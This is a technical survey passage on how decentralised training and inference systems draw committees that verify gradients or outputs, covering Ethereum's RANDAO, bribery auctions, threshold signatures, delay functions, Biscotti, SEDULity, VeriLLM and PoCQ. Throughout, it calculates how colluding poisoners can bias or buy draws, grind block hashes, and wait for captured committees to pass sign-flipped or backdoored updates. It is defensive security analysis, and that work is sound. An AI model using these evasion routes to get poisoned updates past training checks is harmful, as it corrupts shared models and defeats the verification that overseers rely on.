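Alpturer and Weinberg computed the best strategy for a single attacker. They treated manipulation as a repeated decision in which only the attacker's number of final slots carries over to the next epoch, and improved the strategy until it stopped changing. Their model leaves out forks and assumes that everyone else publishes every block, that each slot goes to the attacker with a probability equal to its share of the total stake, and that all blocks are worth the same.

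Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, let the value of blocks vary. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit a proposer can make by choosing and ordering transactions. One of their models adds a bonus worth ten blocks when the attacker publishes at least five in a row, since this might let it distort a price that other programs on the chain rely on. The gains below are relative to honest behaviour under the same rewards:

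| Share of stake | Share of blocks with the best strategy | Gain with equal rewards | Gain with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 4.8% | 10.3–10.6% |

With equal rewards, an attacker with 20% of the stake gains about 49 blocks a day out of 7,200. The bonus makes little difference to small attackers, who rarely get five blocks in a row, but it more than doubles the gain for an attacker with 30%.

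Two other reward models had smaller effects. If 40% of a missed block's reward passes to the next block, a 20% attacker gains 3.5% instead of 3.4%. If a run of k blocks pays k√k, a 15% attacker gains 3.2% instead of 2.7%. Alpturer and colleagues present the models with rewards for consecutive blocks as illustrations, because there is little sign of such profits on Ethereum today. The bonus model may be the most relevant to colluders in a training run, because extra seats on a small checking committee have little value until they add up to a majority.

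These gains are much smaller than some earlier warnings suggested. *RANDAO-based RNG* (Do, Tran and Le, 2024) repeats an estimate by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin that 36% of the stake would be enough to take permanent control of the draw. In Alpturer and Weinberg's model, an attacker with 35% of the stake gets only 37% of the blocks, and one with 45% gets 48.5%. Control of the final slots becomes self-reinforcing only near 50%, and a different calculation on eth2book.info leads to the same conclusion.

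Large staking pools have had chances to manipulate the draw, but Alpturer and Weinberg saw no rise in missed blocks at the end of epochs. This is fairly good evidence against constant manipulation by a large pool. By a rough estimate, an attacker with 20% of the stake would withhold its block about a third of the time when it held only the last slot, which would raise the rate of missed blocks in that slot from about 1% to 6% or more. Occasional manipulation would be harder to detect.

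A penalty for missed blocks could remove the incentive. Alpturer and colleagues tested one that applies to the last eight slots and grows towards the end of the epoch. Missing only the last slot costs eight times as much as missing only the eighth from last, and missing several costs more than the separate penalties combined. For attackers with 5% to 10% of the stake, a large enough penalty made honest behaviour close to optimal. Honest validators would usually lose little from isolated faults, because most faults would happen earlier in the epoch.

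Longer epochs also reduced the gains in all the models. A training run that needs new validators at every step can't use this remedy.

### Selling influence over the draw

A validator that holds the final slots can also sell its choice. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, built a program called PayToBias that runs the auction on Ethereum itself:

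1. The seller publishes the signatures for its final slots in advance, so that everyone can calculate the possible outcomes once the last honest block is in.
2. Other validators bid on the pattern of published and withheld blocks that suits them best.
3. The seller carries out one of the patterns, usually the one with the highest total bids.
4. It sends the program the block records that show which slots it missed, and the program pays out the bids for that pattern.

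Neither side has to trust the other, and the protocol doesn't confiscate anyone's stake for taking part. At July 2025 prices, setting up the program cost $7.84, offering a choice cost $0.57 and collecting the payment cost $0.83.

The bids set the price of the bribe. Suppose one pattern gives a pool two extra blocks, and the seller has to withhold one block to produce it. The pool would pay up to two blocks' rewards, and the seller would accept anything above one. Pools that benefit from the same pattern can combine their bids. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues don't estimate what such a market would pay in practice. The bidding would have to be quick, because the seller's first decision comes only about 12 seconds after the last honest block.

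The auction weakens the assumption that an attacker's power depends on its own stake. The figures for an optimal attacker apply to one that waits to be assigned the final slots, but a bidder can buy the choice from whoever holds them. A poisoner might bid far more than a staking pool because it cares about one particular check rather than block rewards.

### Threshold signatures

Secret sharing, which lets a group rebuild a withheld contribution, could also work for RANDAO. In a scheme by Do and colleagues, each proposer gives an encrypted share of its signature to each of the other 31 proposers in the epoch. They publish these shares only at the end of the epoch, so the proposer in the last slot can't see the result in time to react to it.

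The threshold is the number of shares needed to rebuild a signature. Raising it makes it more likely that too few proposers will publish their shares, which would leave no result. With a lower threshold, colluders are more likely to hold enough shares to rebuild every signature early, wherever their slots are in the epoch. With a threshold of 17, an attacker with 40% of the stake would win at least 17 of the 32 slots in about 9% of epochs. Do and colleagues describe their scheme as preliminary.

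A threshold signature needs less communication. The members of a group set up one signing key together, and each keeps a share. To make a draw, each member uses its share to produce part of a signature on the round number. Any k parts combine into the same full signature, and its hash is the random result. A group of fewer than k members can't learn anything about the result in advance. Withholding a part doesn't change the result, as long as k other parts arrive.

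Two conditions follow for a group of n with b colluders. The colluders must number fewer than k, or they can compute every future result by themselves. The honest members must number at least k, or the colluders can block the draw by staying silent. Together these require

b < k ≤ n − b,

which is possible only if fewer than half of the members collude, so Cleve's limit doesn't apply. *Forking the RANDAO* suggests a similar construction, weighted by stake, for Ethereum, since the chain already relies on an honest majority.

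### Delay functions

A verifiable delay function takes a set time to compute, even with many machines, but anyone can check the answer quickly. Ethereum could run the final RANDAO value through one and use the output as the draw. A proposer would then have to publish or withhold its block before anyone could know how that choice affects the draw. *Forking the RANDAO* notes that if most participants may be dishonest, an unbiased draw has to use some kind of delay function.

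The delay has to be long enough for the fastest attacker. eth2book.info gives the example of a function that takes 20 seconds on the intended hardware and at least five on anyone else's. That delay would be too short for Ethereum, because an attacker with only the last slot has about 12 seconds between the previous block and its own. If its hardware is four times as fast as the intended hardware, the delay has to exceed 48 seconds. For an attacker with the last three slots, it has to exceed 144 seconds. A delay of that length would fit, since the draw doesn't take effect until at least 6.4 minutes later.

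However, Ethereum has no active plan to introduce a delay function, and eth2book.info reports that recent research has made one less likely. The function would probably need special hardware, which Do and colleagues see as a centralising influence. Raikwar and Gligoroski found no formal security analysis of the best-known proposal for combining a delay function with RANDAO.

*Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* asks how long the delay must be to make an attack unprofitable. Suppose the attacker's hardware is a times as fast as normal, costs c per second to run, and brings a reward V if the attack works. Computing a function with a normal delay of T costs the attacker cT/a, so attacking doesn't pay if

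T ≥ aV/c.

With hardware 2.5 times as fast and a rental price of $0.00046 per second, the delay would have to be 3.1 days for a reward of $50 per block and 629 days for a reward of $10,000.

These discouraging figures for delay functions assume that an attacker who pays for the computation always finishes in time to use the answer. But a last revealer has a deadline. If it must decide within 12 seconds and its hardware needs 13, the answer comes too late to use, however cheap the hardware is. The paper explicitly studies the advantage of faster hardware, not withholding. Its formula applies better to someone who can profit from knowing the result early, for instance by trading on it. A peer that has already committed to its gradient and can no longer withhold its contribution gains much less from early knowledge.

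### A random order of reveals

In Commit-Reveal², a protocol by Lee and Gee, a first round of reveals sets the order of the second, which makes it harder for an attacker to go last. But the last participant to reveal in the first round can work out that order before the others and refuse to continue if it doesn't like its position. It would lose its deposit, so the protection again depends on how much the result is worth to that participant.

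With ten participants, running everything on Ethereum used about 2.5 million units of gas (Ethereum's measure of the computing work it charges for). Lee and Gee cut this to about 176,000 by having a leader collect the messages elsewhere and submit only a summary and the final strings. The leader therefore sees the complete result before it reaches the chain, and a colluding leader could withhold it in any draw, whatever the order of the reveals.

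With three participants, the cheaper version cost about $4.46 per draw at average prices from late 2024. Drawing validators this way at every step of a 25,000-step training run would cost about $111,500, or about $17,000 at the much lower gas price that Soóki-Tóth and colleagues used in July 2025.

### A draw for every training step

A threshold signature is probably the best fit for a run like BTARD's, which already assumes an honest majority. Each peer would publish one short message per draw instead of three, and a lost connection wouldn't have to lead to a ban. Honest peers would have to wait for all the gradient hashes before sending their parts of the signature, because colluders could use a few early parts to work out the result.

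When almost half of the peers collude, the draw can tolerate the loss of very few honest peers. With 31 colluders among 64 peers, a threshold of 32 keeps the colluders from computing the draw, but only one of the 33 honest peers can be missing. If two lose their connections, the colluders can stop the draw. With 16 colluders and the same threshold, 16 honest peers can be missing.

Changing membership is a bigger obstacle. The peers have to redistribute the signing key as others come and go, and in the Agora run a machine joined or left about every 45 minutes on average. The peers could do this in batches, but attackers who reached the threshold could then predict every draw until the key next changed, without anyone else noticing. BTARD's current draw doesn't have this weakness, because a random string from one honest peer is enough to keep the result unpredictable.

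A delay function would avoid the shared key. After all the gradient hashes had arrived, every peer would sign the step number, and one machine would run the function on the signatures received by a deadline. If the deadline was two seconds and attackers had hardware four times as fast, the function would have to take more than eight seconds. That fits within the 28.6-second steps of BTARD's language-model run, but not within much shorter ones. The delay function would still work if most peers colluded, but clipping would already have failed, so there would be less to protect.

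Commit-Reveal² is less suited to making a draw at every step, because 64 peers would need 6.4 seconds per draw even if each reveal took only a tenth of a second.

Small runs could use a public draw instead of making their own. Raikwar and Gligoroski mention the League of Entropy, a group of organisations that jointly publish random numbers at regular intervals. A run could also use the RANDAO value from the first Ethereum block after the deadline for gradient hashes. To get a second draw, colluders would have to persuade that block's proposer to withhold it. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* puts the median MEV at about $50 per block in 2023, so the bribe would probably have to be at least that much. In the 16-peer example, a second draw would cut the chance of exposing a colluder at that step from 26% to 7%. At the hypothetical rental price of 50 cents per card-hour, the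 computing for a replacement identity costs about $3, so most poisoners would do better to accept the ban and return under a new identity than to pay the bribe.

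## Biscotti: stake-weighted lotteries and committees that vote

BTARD gives every peer the same chance of becoming a validator, so an attacker with more identities gets more seats. *Biscotti* (Shayan, Fung and colleagues, 2018) weights the draw by stake. It is an early system for training a model between peers without a central server. Peers keep their training data private, so nobody else can recompute their gradients. Instead, a committee compares the updates with one another and votes on which to accept.

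Stake in Biscotti isn't a deposit. Peers earn it when a committee accepts their updates and when they serve on a committee themselves.

### Drawing the committees

Each training round ends with a new block, which records the updated model and everyone's stake. All peers hash the block and look up the result on a ring divided among them in proportion to stake. Suppose the ring runs from 0 to 99 and peers A, B, C and D hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the stake. A gets the numbers 0 to 39, B gets 40 to 69, and so on. If the hash lands on 57, B gets the first committee seat. The peers keep hashing the previous result to fill the next seat until they have a committee of verifiers, who check updates, and a committee of aggregators, who add up the accepted ones.

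In Biscotti, splitting a stake between identities adds no weight in the draw, but it can give a large stakeholder more votes on a committee, because each identity can have only one. On a committee of three, A can never outvote the other two members as a single peer, but if it spread its stake over many identities, it would win at least two seats in about 35% of draws.

### What the verifiers check

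The verifiers use a rule called Multi-Krum, which rejects updates that lie far from most of the others. A verifier collects R updates and assumes that at most f of them are malicious. It scores each update by summing its squared distances to its R − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and accepts the R − f updates with the lowest scores.

Suppose seven peers submit values for one parameter and f is 2. Five honest peers submit 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.1, and two colluders submit −5. Each colluder has only one close neighbour, but the score counts three, so each colluder scores about 70, while no honest peer scores above 0.05. The verifier accepts the five honest values. If four of the seven peers submitted −5, each of them would score zero, the best possible score.

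In Biscotti's default set-up, with 100 peers, each verifier collects 70 updates and accepts 37. An update enters the model only if more than half of the verifiers sign it, which means at least two of the default committee of three.

Like other outlier filters, Multi-Krum can miss false updates that stay close to honest ones. It can also reject honest peers with unusual data. In a later version of the paper, Shayan and colleagues' threat model excludes backdoors and attacks designed around the defence.

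### A private draw with a proof

An update can reveal something about a peer's private data, so peers add random noise to their updates before showing them to the verifiers. The final sum leaves out this noise, so a poisoner could use it to hide a malicious update. For example, if the poisoned value is −5 and the noise is 6, the verifiers see a harmless-looking 1. Biscotti therefore makes every peer commit to its noise for all rounds before training starts, and requires each peer to use noise from other peers, which it selects with a verifiable random function (VRF).

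A VRF combines a private key with an input to produce a random-looking output and a proof. *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, sets out the main requirements. Only one output can be proved valid for each key and input, and anyone with the public key must be able to check the proof. The output must look random to anyone who has neither the private key nor the proof. In one version, the proof is a signature and the output is its hash, much like a proposer's contribution to RANDAO.

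A Biscotti peer uses the latest block's hash as the input and looks up the output on the stake ring to find out whose noise it must use. Nobody else can work this out in advance, so a malicious peer that has committed to useless noise, hoping to expose someone's data, doesn't know whose update it will get. Because the draw is private, the verifiers need the proof. Without it, a poisoner could pick an accomplice whose noise hides its false update and claim that the choice was random.

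Biscotti uses the VRF only for noise. It draws verifiers from the public block hash, so everyone knows who they are before computing the next update. *Algorand* (Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, 2017) describes a cryptocurrency that draws its committee privately. Each user runs a VRF to find out whether they have a seat, and those who do attach the proof to their vote. The chance of getting a seat depends on how much money the user holds. Attackers can't tell which members to corrupt or disconnect until those members have voted, and each member votes only once.

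In a training run, a private draw would hide the honest checkers from poisoners, but colluders would still know which of them had been drawn. If approval takes 13 votes and the colluders hold 13 winning draws between them, they know they can approve anything. Peers can use their keys to calculate their own draws as soon as they know the input, so the input has to stay unknown until peers have committed to their updates. Peers must also register their keys before anyone can predict the input, as in Ethereum.

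### The chance of capturing a majority

Suppose colluders hold a share δ of the stake and a committee has five seats, each drawn independently. The chance that they win three particular seats and lose the other two is δ³(1 − δ)². There are ten ways to choose the three seats, so the chance of winning exactly three is 10δ³(1 − δ)². With δ = 0.3, this is 13.2%. Adding the chances of winning four seats (2.8%) and all five (0.2%) gives a 16.3% chance of winning at least three.

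In general, the chance of committee capture under majority vote is the upper part of a binomial distribution:

P(capture) = Σ C(c, i) · δ^i · (1 − δ)^(c − i), for i from ⌊c/2⌋ + 1 to c.

C(c, i) is the number of ways to choose i seats from c. If one honest checker is enough to expose a false gradient, as in BTARD, colluders need every seat, so their chance of success falls to δ^c.

| Seats | Majority captured, δ = 20% | Majority captured, δ = 30% | Majority captured, δ = 40% | All seats captured, δ = 30% |
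|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 22% | 35% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 6% | 16% | 32% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 5% | 21% | 1 in 70 million |
| 25 | 0.04% | 2% | 15% | 1 in 12 trillion |

At δ = 30%, a committee that decides by majority vote needs 45 seats to be as safe as a five-seat committee under the one-honest-checker rule. Adding seats also helps much less as the colluders' share approaches one half.

The formula slightly overstates the risk for Biscotti, because no peer can take two seats on the same committee. Shayan and colleagues use it as an upper bound and find that 26 seats keep the chance of capture below 1% per round when attackers hold 30% of the stake. They chose the 1% limit because their experiments lasted 100 rounds. But the formula's 0.94% chance per round means a 61% chance of at least one captured committee in 100 rounds. The exact calculation for 200 peers with equal stakes gives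 0.57% per round, or 43% over 100 rounds if the stakes don't change.

### Biscotti under attack

The experiments used poisoned training data. In a handwriting dataset, the malicious peers labelled every 1 as a 7. In a credit-card dataset, they labelled every customer who defaulted as one who paid. Shayan and colleagues varied the share of poisoners from 5% to 50% on the handwriting data. Biscotti performed well with up to 35% poisoners and failed above that.

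Multi-Krum also needed most of the updates to work well. With 30% poisoners, the final model misread all the 1s when verifiers sampled 20% or 40% of the updates, but only 13% of the 1s when verifiers sampled 70%. Stronger privacy made checking harder because heavy noise hid the difference between honest and poisoned updates.

With 30% poisoners and three verifiers, Biscotti eventually reached the same accuracy as ordinary federated learning without an attack, but it needed more rounds. The formula gives the poisoners control of about 22% of committees at the start. During the run, the honest peers' share of the stake rose from 70% to 87%, which lowers that figure to about 5%. With 26 verifiers and 26 aggregators, Biscotti needed no extra rounds. But committee members don't train, so Shayan and colleagues had to raise the number of peers from 100 to 200 to have enough updates to compare.

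These poisoners used bad data in every round, even when most verifiers were honest. Since Biscotti announces its verifiers before peers compute their updates, smarter poisoners could train honestly until they made up a majority of the verifiers. With 30% of the stake and three verifiers per round, they could attack in about one round in five without having any updates rejected, and earn stake in the other rounds.

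The models were also tiny. The handwriting model had 7,850 parameters, and Biscotti took 267 minutes to train it with 200 peers, compared with 21 minutes for ordinary federated learning. The largest model Biscotti could train without failing had 117,540 parameters.

### What 128 seats would cost

Edgington (2026) explains in *Committees* that Ethereum set a minimum committee size of 128 so that an attacker with a third of the validators would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning two-thirds of a committee's seats. He calculates that 109 seats are enough. With 128, the chance is about 5.6 in a quadrillion.

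The extra seats leave a margin in case an attacker can bias the draw. Even an attacker who could choose among 1,024 draws would capture such a committee only about six times in a trillion. But colluders with 30% of the stake who could choose among four draws would capture a five-seat majority committee 51% of the time. Ethereum's committees now vote together in much larger groups, so the minimum committee size no longer matters there.

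If a committee of 26 verifiers decided each step by majority vote in a 25,000-step training run with 30% colluders, the colluders would capture about 236 committees. With 128 verifiers per step, the chance of their capturing even one committee during the run would be about 2%.

An Ethereum validator can check a block with little computation, but a committee of 128 peers would have to do as much work to check one gradient as it takes to compute 128. Suppose a run can use 10% as much computing power for checks as for training, and 30% of its peers collude. With 128 verifiers per check, the run can check one gradient in 1,280, so a poisoner gets about 1,280 false gradients into the model before a check catches it. With one verifier per check, the run can check one gradient in ten. Only 70% of those checks are honest, so a check catches the poisoner after about 14 false gradients on average.

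### Stake that earns more stake

In Biscotti's experiments, each of the 100 peers started with 10 units of stake and gained five for every accepted update or committee seat. With 35 updates per block and three seats on each committee, each round added 205 units of stake. After five rounds, more than half of all stake came from rewards, so control of the committees depended on who had earned the most.

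This helped the honest peers in the experiments because the poisoners kept submitting updates that the verifiers rejected. But Shayan and colleagues acknowledge that a patient attacker could behave honestly, build up stake and then turn against the system. They argue that large stakeholders have a reason not to, since their stake brings a payment at the end of training. As with OVIG's deposits, this may not stop a poisoner.

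Colluders could also use captured committees to take other peers' rewards. Suppose they hold 30% of the stake, earn 30% of the update rewards in ordinary rounds, and have enough peers to fill a block by themselves. If they approve only their own updates whenever they control a three-seat committee, they collect about 45% of all update rewards. Their share of the stake then grows, which makes the next capture more likely. With a 26-seat committee, they would collect about 31%.

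False identities are also a problem in Biscotti. The lottery is weighted by stake, but every identity whose update passes earns a reward, so an attacker with more identities can gain stake faster. Giving every identity the same starting stake, as the experiments did, adds to this advantage. Shayan and colleagues suggest basing initial stake on something outside the system, such as a shared reputation score among organisations.

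### SEDULity: each verifier picks its own stages

*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) describes a blockchain in which miners train models instead of solving useless puzzles. A miner locks up a deposit and gets one ticket in the draw, regardless of its past earnings, though it can spend those earnings on more deposits. The system sorts new deposits by a hash computed partly from the latest block's hash and divides the miners into groups. In the paper's simulation, each group has 20 provers, who train the models, and five verifiers.

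A prover divides its training into stages and uploads the model after each one. When it has finished, each of its five verifiers picks some stages at random and recomputes them. The prover knows from the start who its verifiers are, but not which stages they will choose. If one verifier finds a false stage, the others recompute it too. The verifiers don't have to prove that their choices were random, because one honest verifier is enough to expose the prover. If 30% of miners collude, all five verifiers are colluders in about 0.2% of groups.

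If each honest verifier checks α stages and the prover trained only a share ρ of them honestly, it passes all h honest verifiers with a chance of about

ρ^(αh).

A prover that skips 10% of its stages has a 4% chance of getting past three honest verifiers who check ten stages each. But a poisoner may need to falsify only one stage, and if there are 1,000 stages and five such verifiers, it would go undetected about 95% of the time.

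To discourage verifiers from free-riding, the prover secretly trains some stages with a different random seed, and verifiers earn a bonus for reporting which seed it used. In the worst case, this halves the chance that a check exposes a false stage, because a cheating prover can claim to have used another seed. Cao and colleagues calculate that honest training is still the most profitable choice if the penalty is 1/(2^α − 1) times the task reward, where α is the number of checked stages. For five stages, that is about 3% of the reward. They tested the design only in a simulation, without training any models.

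Groups contain only miners who have just joined or rejoined, so an attacker could try to fill one by entering many deposits at once. Cao and colleagues consider this too expensive to give a consistent advantage. In their simulation, though, only about 17 miners rejoin per block, so an attacker that saved up 83 identities and entered them all in one block would control 83% of the newcomers with less than 8% of all miners. It would then hold all five verifier seats in about 39% of the new groups, and it would get its deposits back if no one caught it.

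### VeriLLM: drawing positions after the commitments

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) checks a language model's answers instead of its training. A model writes its answer one token at a time, but a verifier that already has the full answer can process all the tokens at once. Verification therefore takes about 1% as much computing time as writing the answer. Using 128 verifiers would add about 1.3 times the original computing time, compared with 128 times for checking a gradient.

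1. A central scheduler applies a VRF to the user's request to choose one machine to write the answer and several others to verify it. The proof lets anyone check that the scheduler followed the draw.
2. The verifiers recompute the model's internal values and publish commitments to them.
3. Once the commitments are in, the scheduler uses the VRF again to choose random positions among those values.
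4. The verifiers reveal their values at these positions. A program on a blockchain compares them with the original machine's values, allowing for small rounding differences. The majority verdict decides whether the system accepts the answer.

A verifier that has made up its values can't know which ones it will have to reveal. If half of them are wrong, a check of ten random positions will miss every error once in 1,024 attempts. If only 1% are wrong, the check needs about 690 positions to give similar protection.

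The paper's security analysis describes a simpler draw that uses a public hash of all the commitments. This would be weaker because the last verifier to publish could search for a lucky commitment. If half of the values are wrong and the draw picks ten positions, 1,000 attempts would succeed about 62% of the time. Only the scheduler has the VRF key, so the VRF prevents this search unless the scheduler helps.

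In an experiment with ten machines, collusion succeeded 6.4 times as often when Wang and colleagues removed the VRF. But a fair draw can still give colluders a majority of a small committee. VeriLLM therefore lets a machine appeal to a larger committee if the verifiers reject its answer. If the larger committee accepts it, the verifiers who voted against the answer lose their deposits.

Appeals protect honest machines from captured committees, but a machine whose false answer was accepted has no reason to appeal. VeriLLM then relies on an honest verifier to submit a cryptographic proof of the error, though the paper itself describes such proofs as impractical for large language models.

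## PoCQ: validators known before the update is committed

*PoCQ* (Abed, Sabar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for hospitals to train a shared model without sharing patient data. As in Biscotti, validators compare peers' updates against each other, because nobody can recompute a gradient without the data behind it. PoCQ (Proof of Contribution Quality) uses the hash of the previous block to assign four to six validators to each peer, so everyone knows who will check whom before anyone has committed to an update.

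### One round

1. All peers apply the same public rule to the previous block's hash and get the list of validators for each peer.
2. Each peer trains on its own data and publishes a signed commitment to its update, along with the size of each layer of the update.
3. The peer reveals the update to its validators, who check that it matches the commitment.
4. The validators compare the update's size and direction with the median of the updates they already hold.
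5. Each validator publishes a signed vote. Votes count in proportion to the validator's reputation, and the update passes if more than half of the weight approves it.
6. A lottery weighted by reputation picks a leader, which records the results in a new block. That block's hash assigns the validators for the next round.

The magnitude test measures an update's norm, its length as a vector. Adding a lot of random noise makes an update longer, so the noisy update fails the test. But a poisoner that reverses its honest update from (3, −4) to (−3, 4) passes, because both have a norm of 5. The direction test catches this attack, known as sign flipping, by taking the cosine of the angle between the update and the median. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the experiments, random noise triggered about five magnitude warnings per round and no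 direction warnings, while sign flipping triggered about six direction warnings and hardly any magnitude warnings.

These tests take a validator only 125 milliseconds per round, and the whole protocol makes each round about 8% longer.

PoCQ can suspend a peer whose update fails the tests, but only temporarily, because a hospital with unusual patients might honestly send such an update. It expels a peer only if the public record proves that the peer broke the rules, for instance by copying another peer's update exactly.

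In an earlier version of the paper, each peer formed its own committee by accepting invitations from would-be validators. A poisoner could have accepted invitations from its accomplices, so using a block hash to select the committee is a clear improvement.

### Waiting for a friendly committee

As in Biscotti, a poisoner that can read the assignment in advance can wait until colluders make up most of its committee, and attack then. It doesn't need to influence who audits it, which Abed and colleagues state no peer can do.

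The paper doesn't calculate how often this happens, but a rough estimate follows from its rules. Suppose four of 20 peers collude, all peers have the same reputation, and each committee has five randomly chosen members. A poisoner has three accomplices among the other 19 peers and needs all three on its committee. Of the 11,628 possible committees, 120 include all three, so the chance is about 1%. With eight colluders, the same calculation gives 24%:

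| Validators | Approvals needed | Captured, 4 colluders | Captured, 8 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.4% | 12% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.0% | 24% |
| 6 | 4 | 0% | 9% |

PoCQ also spreads the checking work evenly between peers, so the real chances may differ somewhat.

With committees of five, a poisoner in the group of four waits 97 rounds on average for a captured committee, while one in the group of eight waits about four rounds. All eight can wait at the same time, so in an average round about two of them have a captured committee. Over 100 rounds, the group of eight could get about 190 false updates approved without any rejections, compared with about four for the group of four.

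Unequal reputations can make capture easier. If two colluders each have a reputation of 0.9 and the three honest validators each have 0.5, the colluders outvote them by 1.8 to 1.5. If two colluders were always enough, the chance of capture would rise to 15% for the group of four and 63% for the group of eight. Waiting helps colluders here too, because those that train honestly in the meantime keep their reputations high.

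*A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had already described a committee that peers know in advance. In its system, BFLC, peers that score well in one round can form the committee for the next. Colluders might behave well to win seats, but Li, Chen and colleagues calculated that this attack has a noticeable chance of success only if more than half of the peers are malicious.

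That calculation assumes 1,000 participants and correspondingly large committees. In the attack experiments, about 90 peers were active in each round and 18 served on the committee. If 40% of the active peers colluded and performed as well as the rest, they would win a majority of the seats about 11% of the time.

### Trying different blocks

The leader that builds the previous block may also be able to choose the assignment. In PoCQ, a block includes a timestamp, and a slight change to the timestamp produces a completely different hash and therefore different committees. If timestamps are precise to the millisecond and the other peers accept any time within the last second, a colluding leader can compare 1,000 versions of its block before it publishes one.

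With four colluders and committees of five, about one version in 97 gives a particular poisoner a captured committee, so the leader would almost certainly find one. With eight colluders, the leader could probably find a version that gives six of them captured committees at once, if the committees are roughly independent. If reputations are equal, a colluder leads one round in five when there are four colluders and two in five when there are eight. The same hash seeds the lottery for the next leader, so the leader may also be able to favour an accomplice in that lottery.

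*Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (2026) describes similar attacks on another kind of blockchain. An attacker privately prepares several valid blocks and publishes the one with the most profitable transaction order, or picks a convenient timestamp that the rules allow.

Block hashes are harder to manipulate on chains that use mining, where producing a block takes a lot of computation. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) examined Ethereum's block hashes when Ethereum still relied on mining. Miners with 10% of the computing power could raise the chance of a 1 in a chosen position of the hash from 50% to 53% by discarding blocks that had a 0 there. *Game-Theoretic Randomness for Blockchain Games* (2019) points out that a miner loses the block reward each time it does this. *Bitcoin Beacon* (2016) proved that a cleverer way of extracting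 random numbers from Bitcoin's chain could make the bias at most six times smaller than using one block chosen in advance.

A leader in PoCQ can try many more versions, because each takes only a moment's computation and the leader still publishes a block. PoCQ could prevent this by taking its seed from the leader's signature on the round number, much as RANDAO uses its proposers' signatures. Alternatively, it could follow the design in *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025), which passes a Bitcoin block's header through a verifiable delay function so that a miner has more difficulty biasing the result. Neither change would be enough if peers still learned the assignment before committing to their updates, because a poisoner could wait for a captured committee.

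### Votes that anyone can recompute

PoCQ deals with dishonest validators by making their votes checkable. The layer sizes and the assignments are public, so anyone can repeat the magnitude test and compare the result with a validator's signed vote. A mismatch proves that the validator lied, even if most of the committee lied too.

The scheme in an earlier version of the paper penalised validators that disagreed with the committee's final verdict, which on a captured committee would have been the honest ones. Recomputing the votes avoids this and also stops a captured committee from safely approving an update that is far too large.

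The direction test offers less protection. It needs the full update, which isn't on the blockchain, and PoCQ lets outsiders check the test only when a rejected peer challenges the verdict. An honest peer has good reason to challenge a false rejection, but false approvals go unchecked by outsiders because the poisoner has no reason to challenge them, which is also true of VeriLLM's appeals.

A poisoner can therefore wait until colluders control the committee, then reverse the direction of its update. The layer sizes still look normal, so the public evidence supports the approval and nobody opens the direction test. The colluders outvote any honest validators on the committee.

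A few reversed updates might not do much harm. If two of 20 equally weighted updates of the same size are reversed, they cancel two honest ones, and the model's step shrinks to about 80% of its normal length. With six reversed, it shrinks to about 40%. An attacker could also use the same approvals to try to plant a backdoor.

### False accusers and false approvers

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Attacks and Defense in the Social Internet of Things*, distinguish bad-mouthing, in which attackers give honest participants false negative ratings, from ballot stuffing, in which they cast many votes to raise their own side's standing. In a simulation of 100 devices that rated one another, bad-mouthing was among the fastest and most damaging of seven attacks, while ballot stuffing did the least damage.

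The order could easily be different in a training run, because a false approval lets a poisoned update into the model that every peer uses, while a false accusation excludes one honest update or, at worst, one honest peer.

Abed and colleagues tested only false accusations. In their experiments, 20 peers with considerably different data trained an image classifier on pictures of colon tissue. With three, six and nine false accusers, PoCQ removed all of them and no honest peers. Accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.8%, compared with 77.6% when nobody attacked. This is strong evidence that recomputing votes works against false accusers, even when they make up 45% of the peers.

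PoCQ did less well when six false accusers and four poisoners attacked together. It removed all six accusers, but it also suspended four honest peers and left the poisoners in place. The poisoners' share of active peers rose from 20% to 40%, and accuracy fell to 67.7%. Their attack was designed to keep their updates within the normal range, so they didn't need dishonest validators to get those updates approved.

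None of the experiments had validators knowingly approve an accomplice's false update. They therefore don't show how PoCQ would perform if colluders waited until they controlled a committee before submitting false updates.

Li and colleagues did test false approvals in BFLC. Malicious committee members gave malicious updates scores of 90% to 100%, and the system took the median of the members' scores. BFLC tolerated a much higher share of malicious peers than plain averaging or taking the median of each parameter. The malicious updates were random noise, though, and the experiment doesn't appear to have included attackers that waited until they controlled a committee.

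### Why the median fails at half

A captured committee is a problem even when colluders are a small minority, but PoCQ's tests also stop working if attackers make up half of the peers. Abed and colleagues increased the number of sign-flipping attackers among the 20 peers and measured the effect:

| Sign-flipping attackers | Accuracy | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.6% | 11% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 96% |

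Suppose nine peers submit values for one parameter. Five honest peers submit 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.1, and four attackers submit −1. The median is 0.9, so the attackers look wrong. If another attacker replaces one honest peer, the median becomes −1 and the honest peers look wrong. Validators then start rejecting honest updates. The resulting suspensions leave fewer honest peers to compare with, which makes the next median even worse.

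Larger committees did not help because the validators' standard of comparison comes from the active peers as a whole, and a larger committee using the same bad standard makes the same mistake. Adding honest validators can't solve this problem, although it can make dishonest validators less likely to capture the committee.

Random noise was much less harmful than sign flipping. Accuracy was still 73.1% with 11 attackers, because each attacker's noise pointed in a different direction, so the attackers couldn't move the median together. Two earlier blockchain-based systems, VBFL and LBFL, also failed against ten sign-flipping attackers, with accuracies of 18.6% and 4.7%.

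Recomputation doesn't have this limit, because an honest validator gets the same answer whether one peer or 19 are dishonest. BTARD needs an honest majority for other reasons, such as clipping.

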